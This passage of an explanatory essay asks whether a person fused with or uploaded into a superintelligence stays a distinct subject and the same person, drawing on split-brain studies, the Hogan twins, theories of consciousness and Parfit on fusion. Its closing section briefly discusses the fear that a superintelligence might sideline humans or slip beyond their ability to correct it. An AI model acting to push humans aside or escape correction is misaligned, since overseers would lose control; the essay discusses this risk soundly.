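The disagreement continued at a conference in March 2026. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, argued again that a split brain need not contain two agents. Michael Miller, a former student of Gazzaniga's, then described a new group of patients in Germany. Some did a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking and showed no sign of a unified control system. Both accounts are short conference abstracts. The two teams tested different patients, and split-brain patients vary a good deal, so each team could be right about its own. More tests may be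 hard to arrange because the operation is now rare. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto calls these patients the only way to find out what happens when large parts of a brain stop communicating.

Miller's group also studied a patient who still had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum because his surgeon had to stop early. They expected him to have most of the usual difficulties, but six years after the operation he had none, and his brain activity looked normal. Tyler Santander and colleagues report the scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. Evidently a brain's unity is not proportional to the number of fibres between its halves, so a fairly thin link might be enough to join Ada to the superintelligence. But Ada and the superintelligence would have no shared history,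 whereas the two halves of the patient's brain had developed together and had six years after the operation to form new routes for their signals.

A better test would bypass hands and speech. Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2026) also lists a scanner experiment in which researchers show an instruction to one half of the brain, ask the patient to imagine a movement or a place, and check whether both halves respond alike. So far, researchers have tried it only on 25 healthy people.

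### Two brains with a bridge

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins born in Canada in 2006, have a thin band of tissue between their brains that appears to link one twin's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most signals from the senses, so each twin may receive some of what her sister's body detects.

The twins are the nearest human case to two connected uploads, but the evidence about them is poor. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) found that nobody had done a controlled study. *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) still had to rely mainly on newspaper articles and television documentaries.

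| What people report | Basis for the report |
|---|---|
| Light in one twin's eyes produces activity in the other's brain | Their neurosurgeon's test with a strobe light and scalp electrodes when they were two; he did not publish it |
| Each twin can move some of the other's limbs | A documentary's account of a brain scan, and filmed behaviour |
| Tatiana can describe what Krista sees while her own eyes are covered | Informal demonstrations on film |
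| One twin tastes what the other eats | Family stories and film |
| They talk to each other silently | The twins' own statements on film |

Some neuroscientists told Dominus that scalp electrodes can't show precisely which brain region is responding, though most would accept the strobe result as a sign of some connection. The stories are less reliable. In Dominus's article, Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana tries to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista eats it, but in the documentary Cochrane cites, Tatiana likes it and Krista objects. The twins may have changed their minds, but a careful study would have recorded who tasted what. Cochrane suggests an easy test of the silent conversations, in which the twins silently agree on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment.

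The twins Krista and Tatiana are probably not a single subject. They have different personalities, they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. After a sledging accident in which Tatiana landed on her buttock, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her. It is much harder to tell whether the twins ever share one sensation or only have two similar ones. Cochrane argues that no practical test could decide, because both possibilities fit anything the twins might say or do.

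Cochrane thinks the twins probably share some experiences. Neuroscientists have found no central place where everything must arrive before it becomes conscious, so he argues that each detail of an experience is located where the brain processes it. Much of the processing of pain happens in the thalamus or earlier. If something hurts Krista's arm, the signal reaches Tatiana only after Krista's brain has done this processing, so part of the pain would be a single experience that both twins have. The argument is weakest if pain becomes conscious only through activity across the rest of the brain, which the twins don't share. Cochrane answers that this wider activity could make the pain conscious without making a second copy of it. He may be right, but choosing between the two accounts requires a theory of consciousness that nobody has yet established.

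Cochrane also describes a test that would work in principle, which is to try to change the quality of the pain for one twin but not the other. If this can be done, there are two pains, and if it is impossible, there is one. No neuroscientist has enough control over a living brain to try it. Engineers could adjust any simulated neuron in two linked uploads, but they would still need to know that they had changed the pain itself and not just what the upload said about it.

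### What the theories predict for Ada

Integrated information theory, which measures how thoroughly a system's parts affect one another by a quantity called Φ, has an exclusion rule. When conscious systems would overlap, only the one with the highest Φ has experiences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superintelligence alone has a Φ of 50, Ada alone has 10, and the two together have 49.99. The superintelligence beats the combined system, so Ada and the superintelligence are separate subjects. The engineer adds a few more connections, and the combined figure rises to 50.01. Now only the combined system is conscious. Ada's memories and voice would continue, but Ada as a separate subject would have ceased to exist, and nobody need have noticed. (This assumes hardware with the brain-like physical connections that the theory requires.)

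Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports the theory, told the 2026 conference that it predicts the same switch in reverse. As a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres should at some point turn one mind into two. He thinks the German patients support this, since those with complete cuts seem divided while the man with a centimetre left uncut seems to have one mind. But both results would also be consistent with a theory on which the mind divides gradually. Distinguishing the theories would require evidence from partway through the cut, when patients are normally under anaesthetic.

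Global workspace theory gives a different answer. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that processes such as speech, planning and memory can all use it. Ada and the superintelligence would be one subject if a single broadcasting system served them both, and two if each had its own. A shared memory store would not be enough to make them one, because the superintelligence could look up Ada's memory of the lemon without sharing her broadcasting system. They would be much closer to having one workspace if whatever Ada was thinking about automatically reached the superintelligence's planning as well as her own.

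If the superintelligence thought much faster than Ada, sharing a workspace would be awkward, because each of Ada's thoughts would occupy it while the superintelligence waited. The superintelligence would probably need a faster workspace of its own.

Even at equal speeds, the theory may not yield a definite number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a system with two clusters of processes, in which some information reaches both clusters, some reaches only one, and some reaches a few processes in each. They ask whether information that reaches 85% of the processes counts as globally available. The basic idea of a workspace doesn't set an exact cut-off.

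The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *Combining Minds* (2019), rejects the assumption that a larger mind must replace the smaller ones. According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, Roelofs holds that every collection of things is a conscious subject. On this view, Ada, the superintelligence, and the two together are three subjects even before the engineer connects them. More connections would make the combined subject more intelligent and more unified, but Ada would still exist within it.

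Unlike the exclusion rule, this view allows Ada to remain conscious inside the larger mind. But if every collection is conscious, so is the collection of Ada's hardware and a teaspoon in the next room, and surviving as a subject means little. Ada could survive without keeping her own memories or having any say in what the larger mind did. Someone who rejects Roelofs's view of teaspoons could still think that minds can contain minds. A functionalist, for example, might say that Ada remains conscious as long as her part of the system keeps working as it did before, whatever else it belongs to. The exclusion rule contradicts this, but a functionalist has no obvious reason to accept the rule.

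### A number between one and two

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that there may be stages at which the number of subjects is neither one nor two. They borrow a case from Roelofs in which someone joins two brains, one neural connection at a time. Roelofs can accept that the number of subjects stays the same throughout, and a few philosophers deny that there are any subjects at all. Everyone else has to say that the number changes, either suddenly or gradually.

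They think a sudden change is implausible because each new connection makes so little difference. Defenders of a sudden change must also claim that no way of joining any two minds could pass through an intermediate stage. Even freezing water, which looks sudden, has intermediate stages when examined closely.

To show what an intermediate stage might be like, they describe two aliens whose brains overlap. At first each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor. These are plainly two subjects. Much later the aliens share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot and the other a red dot. This looks like one subject who is very slightly divided. Somewhere in between, they share half their experiences, and neither "one" nor "two" seems right.

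A natural objection is that nobody can imagine being one and a half subjects. We can imagine feeling the warmth of tea together with the taste of cake, or feeling them separately, but not half together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this is contradictory, because we would have to form one unified image of experiences that aren't fully unified. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that such experiences are possible.

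They also acknowledge a more technical objection. Some philosophers hold that nothing at the most basic level of reality is vague, and that the unity of experience belongs to that level. If both claims are true, there is always a definite answer to whether two experiences belong together. The objection would rule out cases with no definite number of subjects, but it would allow a definite fraction, such as exactly 1.34. It has little force against functionalists, who think unity depends on how a system's parts interact, because interaction comes in degrees. It is a much more serious problem for anyone who thinks consciousness is a basic ingredient of the world.

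### Would uploads melt into a hive mind?

Torres expects uploads to share so much that they become one hive mind. Uploads could share memories easily if engineers solved the translation problem, but sharing memories would not by itself merge them into one mind.

If Ada sends a friend a copy of her memory of her mother's kitchen, the friend now remembers a kitchen he never visited. But he still has his own plans, and he can think about the kitchen while Ada thinks about something else. Even if they used a single stored memory, their trains of thought could remain separate. According to reports, the Hogan twins disagree about ketchup even though they share sensations that no other two people share.

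The AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines something close to Torres's scenario, but without the minds melting together. In a collection of quotations, he describes a "mindplex", whose members could put thoughts directly into one another's minds, temporarily adopt one another's goals, and even fuse and then separate, though the experience would change them. Each member would keep its own goals, knowledge and model of itself. The mindplex is a coherent alternative to the hive mind, but nobody has built one, so it isn't evidence about what uploads would do.

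Two uploads would be much more likely to become one mind if they lost their separate processes for attending and deciding. If one process chose what both of them thought about next, and neither could keep anything from it, little would separate them. Torres would need to show that uploads would be pushed into that arrangement, perhaps by competition or by whoever owned the hardware. The arrangement might also be hard to undo. Yampolskiy lists as open questions whether two uploads could be combined into a single mind and whether anyone could reverse the process.

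### Many people fused with one host

Ten thousand people fused with one superintelligence might have no direct connections with one another. Ada and another resident, Ben, would each share a great deal with the host but might share very little with each other. Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss a similar pattern in an imaginary octopus-like creature. Each arm's experiences are unified with those of the head but not with those of the other arms. If experience can work like that, the host would have thousands of partly overlapping fields of experience, and the number of subjects might have no definite value between 1 and 10,001.

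The exclusion rule doesn't allow overlapping subjects, but it could divide the residents in a strange way. The group with the highest Φ might consist of the host and 6,000 of the residents, because including the other 4,000 would lower Φ. Those 4,000 could remain conscious as individuals, while the 6,000 would no longer be separate subjects. An engineer who rewired the machine to save electricity could unintentionally move people from one group to the other.

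Under global workspace theory, the number of minds would depend on how the host distributes information. If Ben's thoughts reached the host but never Ada, she and Ben could remain separate subjects. If the host broadcast everyone's thoughts to everyone, they would come much closer to being one. But a single workspace can't hold ten thousand people's thoughts at once, so most of them would have to wait or go unnoticed.

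The number of subjects also affects how much suffering there is. A fault in the host might make all ten thousand residents feel a burning pain. If each resident's brain model produces its own pain, there are ten thousand pains. If they all draw on one process in the host, then on Cochrane's view there may be a single pain that ten thousand people have, even though each of them would complain just as much.

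## Would it still be the same person?

Even if Ada's upload is conscious, has a mind of its own and remembers her mother's kitchen, it could be someone other than Ada. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and therefore has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

In *The unimportance of identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit separates two senses of "identical". Things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, as two new copies of a novel nearly are, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. Ada at six and Ada at sixty are the same person, though they are not much alike. A perfect upload would be qualitatively identical to Ada's mind at the moment of the scan, but it is disputed whether it would also be Ada.

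### Four accounts of survival

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson defends the view that a person is a living organism. The animal Ada sees in the mirror has her weight, temperature and habits. If she is that animal, she exists for exactly as long as it does.

Richard Swinburne and some other philosophers believe that each person has an immaterial soul and goes wherever the soul goes. This is one kind of "further-fact" view, on which survival depends on something beyond the facts about body and psychology. We can't use the soul view to decide whether a person survives uploading unless we know what happens to the soul when the brain is scanned. The soul might follow the memories, stay with the body or leave both, and the upload would talk the same way in each case.

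The most popular account of personal identity is psychological. A person is psychologically connected to an earlier one through direct links such as memories, intentions and traits, but these links fade. In a story by the philosopher Thomas Reid, a general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being flogged at school. The general has forgotten the flogging, yet he is still the same person as the boy who was flogged. So most defenders of the account rely on psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections, which links the general to the boy through the officer.

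Parfit thinks people who hope to survive have reason to care whether someone in the future will be psychologically connected to and continuous with them, rather than whether that person will be them. He calls this connection and continuity, with the right kind of cause, relation R. In ordinary life, relation R always comes with identity, so nobody has to choose between the two.

The table assumes that the upload is conscious and works perfectly.

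| Account | Scan and copy, original destroyed | Scan and copy, original still alive | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living organism | Ada dies | Ada is the woman on the table; the upload is someone new | Ada may live for a time with an artificial brain in her own body, but she can't move to a computer |
| Soul | Ada survives only if her soul follows the data | Ada is presumably the woman on the table | Nobody could tell whether or when the soul left |
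| Psychological continuity | Ada survives | Both candidates qualify, so the account needs an extra rule | Ada survives |
| Identity is not what matters | About as good as survival | Ada has what matters in both of them | About as good as survival |

### The duplication objection

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who writes about AI and the mind, is a well-known critic of the belief that people could survive by uploading. She stresses that a scan need not harm the original. If a scanner copied Ada and left her alive and conscious, few people would say that she had moved into the computer, and it is hard to see how killing her during the scan would have moved her there.

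Chalmers sets out this reasoning with an imaginary man called Dave, whose upload is DigiDave:

1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
3. So DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.

A related problem arises when a technician sends the same data to two computers. If the original Ada is the same person as each upload, then the uploads must be the same person as each other. But they are plainly two people, and one might be bored while the other is asleep.

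Some defenders of psychological continuity therefore add a rule that people survive only if there is no branching. Olson objects that, under this rule, a harmless scan would end Ada's life if a technician then ran the copy, because two people would now be continuous with her. He adds that if Martians were secretly copying his brain, he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and a new person with his memories would finish it.

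He also imagines that two societies own a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica about his work, since it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract visitors. Neither society could do anything differently from the other. If running the scan is enough to bring Wittgenstein back, nobody can make a mere replica of him.

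One reply is to reject premise 2 by holding that people survive as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The upload would be Ada if her brain was gone, but not if it was still working. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the upload's identity depend on whether a brain in another room still works.

On David Lewis's alternative view, the original Ada was two people all along, who shared a body and a life until the scan. Parfit replied that this doesn't restore the link between identity and what matters, because the stage they share before the division is related in the way that matters to both later lives, though each person lives only one of them.

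Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is Parfit's, which treats the scan as a division. Ada is not numerically identical to either successor, but each is related to her in the way that normally makes survival worth having. As Parfit noted, someone who uses "survive" in this looser sense can say that she survives as both. The duplication objection gives good grounds for denying that the upload is numerically Ada. Its weakest step is therefore the inference that she dies, which follows only if numerical identity is what she should care about.

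Parfit's reply also has an uncomfortable consequence. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that a machine on Earth scans him without destroying him, but damages his heart. His replica on Mars is healthy and will live for another forty years. It will feel nothing when the man on Earth has his heart attack. Parfit denies that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death. The woman on the table with a few days to live might find this very hard to believe, even if she saw clearly that her upload would look after her sister.

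### Can a person be sent as a message?

Olson thinks the puzzles about copies come from a deeper problem, because they apply equally to the teleporters in *Star Trek*. People are material things, he argues, and a material thing can change its matter bit by bit but not all at once, which is why nobody can send a shoe by telegraph. A scan gathers information about Ada's brain, but every atom of the brain stays behind or is discarded.

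Enthusiasts often answer that a person is a pattern. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts even though the water is always new. Olson objects that patterns don't change. If someone moves a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern has not become circular. Ada changes when she falls asleep and wakes up, so she can't be a pattern. She may be an instance of one, but so are ordinary objects such as shoes.

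Goldwater agrees in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading would require a mind to be something abstract. Ada could then have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. He points out that the leading theories of personal identity all treat a mind as a particular thing, so an optimist about uploading can't simply adopt one of them.

Olson thinks the best defence of uploading is the theory that things have parts in time as well as in space, and that any parts together make up a further thing. On this theory, there is an object made up of Ada until midnight and a computer afterwards. But that object would exist even if nobody had scanned her, so its existence doesn't show that Ada is that object rather than the one that ends at midnight.

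The organism view has its own difficulty with brain transplants. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, imagines a patient dying after a car crash who must choose between two operations. Doctors can scan the patient's brain into a supercomputer that will control a new body, or transplant the brain itself into a new body, which is dangerous. Someone who distrusted uploads might choose the transplant. But if the brain is just another organ, transplanting it leaves the patient behind, as transplanting a kidney leaves the donor behind. People who think the transplant would save the patient don't really believe that a person is an animal. They may believe that a person is a brain, which would count equally against the idea that someone could survive as an upload.

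### One per cent a month

Chalmers argues for optimism by imagining a gradual replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, until no neurons are left after 100 months. Dave seems to be the same person after the first month, and still the same after the second. If he remains the same person from each month to the next, the wholly artificial Dave at the end is the same person as the original Dave.

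Anyone who rejects this has to name a month in which Dave died. Chalmers can then divide that month's work into smaller steps, until the critic has to say that replacing one neuron killed Dave, even though people lose neurons all the time and survive.

His other argument starts from Dave's being awake throughout:

1. Replacing one neuron, or a few, doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness.
2. If nothing interrupts it from one moment to the next, it is continuous through the whole process.
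3. If it is continuous, there is a single stream of consciousness.
4. If there is a single stream, Dave survives.

(The first step assumes that the circuits support experience at all, which is the job of Chalmers's separate argument about fading experience.)

He then imagines the replacement happening faster. If Dave can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which looks very much like destructive uploading. So if Dave survives gradual replacement, perhaps he would survive a sudden transfer too.

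The argument is weakest where it adds up small steps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Chalmers acknowledges that survival might come in degrees, so that Dave survives each month almost completely and the whole process hardly at all. He finds this counterintuitive, and worries it would mean that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains is slowly killing us. A defender of the organism view can answer that a living body rebuilds itself out of food, whereas the circuits are installed ready-made and do nothing to keep an animal alive.

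Chalmers thinks someone who is pessimistic about surviving an upload should still accept that gradual uploading is survival, but resist that conclusion for sudden uploading. Perhaps identity has to be preserved through the partly replaced brains in between, much as a ship whose planks are replaced over many years seems to stay the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch does not. His own instincts favour optimism, and he is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival, but he says he would hesitate before having his brain destroyed in a scan.

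### Does speed matter?

*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) argues that this compromise is unstable. It connects the two methods through an imaginary third one. Billions of tiny devices enter the brain, and each learns the behaviour of one neuron. A master switch then makes all the devices take over at once.

This instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, because the new brain appears where the old one was instead of across the room. It differs from gradual replacement only in speed. If neither distance nor speed affects survival, a person must survive both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or neither.

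In a 2012 paper that Wiley and Koene quote, Schneider and Joseph Corabi object that a person who went from a brain to a computer would move in an "oddly discontinuous" way, without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that gradual replacement has the same feature. A device can't occupy exactly the same space as its neuron, so each neuron's job jumps somewhere between 10 and 100 microns. Over 86 billion neurons, the jumps add up to

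86 billion × 10 to 100 microns = 860 to 8,600 kilometres.

They ask what difference a few metres can make after that. The sum is less impressive than it looks, because if a thousand people each take one step, nobody has walked a kilometre. But they are right that the gradual method doesn't avoid jumps.

A similar argument applies to speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and doing it in one day means replacing about a million a second. If slow replacement saves Ada and instant replacement kills her, there must be either an exact rate at which she stops surviving or a range of rates at which the result is partly Ada and partly someone new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, because the procedure ends with exactly the same object at every speed. They also reject the comparison with a heap of sand, because everyone agrees that a heap differs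 from a single grain, but people dispute whether slow and instant replacement have different outcomes.

The argument depends on their assumption that the final objects match down to the last atom. Even an exact match doesn't show that the same person is present, because identity over time concerns an object's history as well as its present state. In Olson's example, someone might make an atom-for-atom replica of the Rosetta Stone, but only the original would have been carved in the second century BC. A pessimist can likewise say that one artificial brain grew out of Ada's brain and the other came from a file.

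The assumption also fails for a hosted mind. Wiley and Koene make the products match by supposing that engineers use the scan to build a physical brain from artificial neurons. Ada's upload would instead be a program running on someone else's processors, so anyone who believed that survival required a particular kind of physical object could still treat the two methods differently.

Wiley and Koene's main conclusion is that people should either accept both gradual and sudden transfer or reject both, and they urge acceptance. Olson also sees no good reason to allow the gradual transfer and forbid the sudden one, but rejects both.

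### Can one person become two?

If both methods can preserve a person, we still need to explain what happens when the original also survives. Wiley and Koene favour branching identity, a theory that Michael Cerullo developed in detail. On this theory, one mind can split into several, each continuing the original as fully as the others. If a scan leaves Ada unharmed, the theory implies that her consciousness continues both in the woman on the table and in the computer. Carboncopies has since published a defence of the theory for cases where people stay awake while a machine copies them.

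Cerullo's main argument starts with a machine that swaps Ada's neurons for artificial ones and back again every 30 milliseconds, faster than she could notice. If only the biological brain could be Ada, she would stop existing and a new person would begin, perhaps in the middle of a single moment of experience, and nobody would notice. Cerullo finds this too absurd to accept. But a new person with all of Ada's memories would naturally feel like Ada, so both sides should expect her to notice nothing.

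He also cites split-brain patients as a real case of branching, although Pinto's experiments cast doubt on whether those patients have two minds. The two Adas can't be numerically identical to each other, so branching identity has to mean something looser than being one and the same person. That makes it hard to distinguish from Parfit's view that what matters in survival can hold between one person and two successors.

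Another limit of branching identity is that it covers Ada's copies but not her fusion. Cerullo proposes that a successor must contain at least half of the original's psychological structure, and he assumes that it contains nothing from anyone else. He sets merging aside until there is a better theory of consciousness.

### What people think

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives. Of the about 1,000 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27.5% "survival", while 18.4% gave some other answer. Opinion was closer on whether someone survives if a machine destroys them and rebuilds them from new matter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival.

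The result on uploading at first looks odd, because 43.7% of respondents in the same survey favoured a psychological view of identity, which seems to imply that a person would survive a good upload. Only 19.1% favoured a biological view and 14.9% a further-fact view. Some respondents probably doubted that an emulation would be conscious, since only 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems will be. A biological duplicate doesn't raise that doubt, which may explain much of the gap between the two questions.

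In the survey's 2009 edition, which covered a narrower group of philosophers, people's verdicts on the rebuilding machine tended to match their theories, though far from perfectly. Chalmers reports that 67% of those who held a psychological view favoured survival and 22% favoured death, compared with 12% and 70% of those who held a biological view. Neither survey's results on uploading or the rebuilding machine show who is right. The 2020 uploading question was also in the required set for only a sixth of respondents, and the others who answered it chose to.

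There is less evidence about everyone else. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about themselves in 200 years' time, after a destructive upload, as about themselves today. The survey's write-up calls this baffling, and people who answer cryonics surveys are not typical. In another survey, of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and felt that their lives mattered were the least likely to morally approve of uploading. However, someone could think that a person survives uploading and still disapprove of it.

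### When two people become one

All these questions concern a person who moves or divides. Fusion is the reverse of division. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) discusses it in a short but influential passage, in which two people fall unconscious, their bodies grow together, and one person wakes up.

The person formed by the fusion could keep both sets of memories. Parfit calls them quasi-memories, or q-memories, because an ordinary memory has to be of one's own past. A q-memory is an apparent memory that depends, in the way memories normally do, on an experience that somebody had, not necessarily the person remembering it. The new person could have q-memories of two childhoods without having to decide whose they were.

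Character is harder to combine. Some traits and plans fit together. In Parfit's example, he likes the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, while his partner likes the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua. The new person can enjoy both artists and visit both cities. Other traits conflict, as when Parfit hates red hair and votes Labour while his partner loves red hair and votes Conservative. If the feelings are equally strong, they cancel out, and the new person is indifferent to red hair and has no settled party. If one is stronger, it survives in a weaker form. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare adds that nobody can be both an optimist and a pessimist, or both intend and not intend to go shopping.

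Parfit thought it was less absurd to call fusion death than to call division death, because division leaves two people just like the original and fusion leaves none. He still argued against calling fusion death. People often welcome treatments that change their character, and he thought only the very self-satisfied would regard losing a few traits as dying. People could also choose a fusion partner as carefully as a spouse, perhaps after a trial. He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive, so what matters in survival must come in degrees.

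In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses fusion in terms of relation R. The person who wakes up is psychologically connected to each of the original two, but less strongly than people normally are to themselves the next day. Fusion may therefore be partly like death for each partner, to a degree that should depend on what that partner loses. Someone might not mind losing a dislike of red hair but grieve the loss of a lifelong political commitment.

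Parfit did not think he had settled the matter. When a critic said that fusion was hard even to imagine, Parfit (1987) agreed that it "raises many doubts" and said he had therefore given it "little more than a glance". The doubts are serious, because a surgeon can't subtract a love of red hair from a hatred of it as if they were quantities, and a political commitment is closely connected to a person's beliefs, friends and memories. But the main point still holds, since any way of combining two characters must lose something.

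### When one partner is vastly larger

Parfit's partners are roughly equal, and each can expect to shape about half of the result. Ada's partner is a superintelligence. To see what difference this makes, imagine a scale from −10 for reckless to +10 for cautious. Ada is at +8 and the superintelligence is at −4. If they count equally, the fused being ends up at +2, the average. If the superintelligence counts 1,000 times as much because it supplies that much more of the processing, the result is

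(8 − 4 × 1,000) ÷ 1,001 ≈ −3.99.

Ada has moved nearly 12 points, while the superintelligence has moved about a hundredth of a point. The scale and the weights are invented, and engineers might give her more influence than her share of the hardware. But unless they do, hardly any of Ada's character survives fusion, while the superintelligence's stays almost the same.

Her memories could survive much better. A superintelligence would have ample room to store them all, and the fused being could describe the kitchen in perfect detail. It might hold those memories as a museum holds a family's letters that it has bought. Someone who identified survival with memory would say that Ada had survived intact, while someone who cared about her loyalties, caution and plans would say that she had nearly disappeared. Parfit's relation R includes all of these, which makes his account harder to apply but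 also more believable.

The comparison with marriage also fails, because Ada could try fusion only on a copy of herself, and the copy could not go back.

### A tenth each year

Fusion might also happen slowly. Suppose that each year the host permanently replaces a tenth of Ada's remaining original memories and traits with material of its own. If every memory and trait counts equally, the share of the original left after *n* years is 0.9^*n*.

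| Years | Ada's original memories and traits left | Share of her mind unchanged since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 92% |
| 7 | 48% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.9% |

After seven years, less than half of the original Ada is left. Yet each year's version shares at least nine tenths of its contents with the previous year's, and that share rises over time because less of the original remains to be replaced.

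Ada has survived by the standard of psychological continuity. Parfit counts two people as strongly connected if they share at least half the direct links that normally hold from one day to the next. Ada easily passes this test at every step if we apply it loosely to years instead of days, so the chain from her first year to her fiftieth is unbroken. But she has mostly gone if we judge by her direct links to the first Ada. Fewer than half of those links remain by year seven, and almost none remain by year fifty.

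Both judgements are correct, but they concern different relations. Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being related, which has no degrees and passes along a chain, and connectedness to being closely related, which fades a little with each step. A woman is related to her great-great-grandmother just as truly as to her mother, but not as closely.

Chalmers considers a similar case, in which someone gradually enhances a mind until its design is completely different. He thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives if each stage has a fair degree of psychological continuity with the last. Ada's fusion meets that condition. But before agreeing to the fusion, she would surely want to know whether anyone in year fifty would still love her sister, and continuity between stages doesn't guarantee that anyone would.

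Ordinary people also change gradually. Wiley and Koene point out that a man of eighty may have nothing left of the boy he was, yet nobody says that the boy died. If gradual change were enough to kill Ada, it would seem to kill everyone who lives long enough. But an ordinary person's new traits mostly grow out of the old ones, through choices, quarrels and second thoughts, while Ada's come from the host. It is unclear whether a person can survive changes caused in this way, and the answer probably depends on how far she can examine each change and refuse it.

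The pace could also differ. If the yearly loss depended on the time Ada experienced, and the host ran her at 1,000 times normal speed, seven years would pass for her in about two and a half days. If her sister said goodbye on a Friday, less than half of Ada could be left by Monday.

The same process could be happening to Ben, another resident. If the host gives Ada and Ben the same new material, then after fifty years each would share 0.5% of their contents with the person they used to be and at least 99% with the other. An unbroken chain would still lead from Ada to one of the resulting minds and from Ben to the other, but their families would need the host's records to tell which was which.

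## Would fusion keep humans in control of AI?

Ada might accept losing most of her character if fusion gave humanity a lasting say in what the superintelligence did. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both recommended merging with AI for similar reasons. They fear that a superintelligence would push humans aside if they were separate from it, and hope that it wouldn't if they were part of it.

### The case for merging

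If AI systems keep improving and people don't, people will understand less and less of what the systems are doing, until they can no longer spot or correct mistakes. People could lose control this way without being attacked. Those who were part of the most capable system would improve whenever it did, so they could keep up.

Advocates also argue that merging would anchor the system's values to human ones. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about in a form that a machine would reliably follow. A human mind already contains those values, including some that its owner has never put into words. If that mind took part in the superintelligence's decisions, its values would influence them. Strad, a recent graduate who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this would tie an AI's motives to ours more strongly than programming could. Strad also asks whether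 being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another. Otherwise, he guessed, humans might be only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) In June 2025, TechRadar quoted him as writing that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026 he tweeted that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts the tweet with the essay. The two are consistent if merging means using an implant, but much less so if it means fusion.

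Musk told the makers of a television programme that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, he said people will not be able to outsmart a digital superintelligence, so "if you cannot beat them, join them". He put the chance that Neuralink would make this possible only at "above zero percent", but said it would grow as the company made progress.

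Kurzweil is less worried, because he doesn't see AI as a rival. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that engineers model AI on human intelligence to amplify it, as a smartphone already does. He added that the cloud link he expects would be like having the phone inside one's mind. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* counts the "fusion of man and machine" among several breakthroughs that people will probably need to keep their collective grasp on the world. Czarnecki gives enhanced humans the most definite job, steering AI on behalf of everyone else.

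### Merge Labs

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders launched Merge Labs to pursue the idea. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI, and that Altman sits on its board. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes him as a co-founder "in a personal capacity".

The company wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain. But ultrasound can't resolve details smaller than about a hundred microns, several times the width of a typical neuron's cell body. The team hopes to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the proteins would presumably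 be delivered by gene therapy, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

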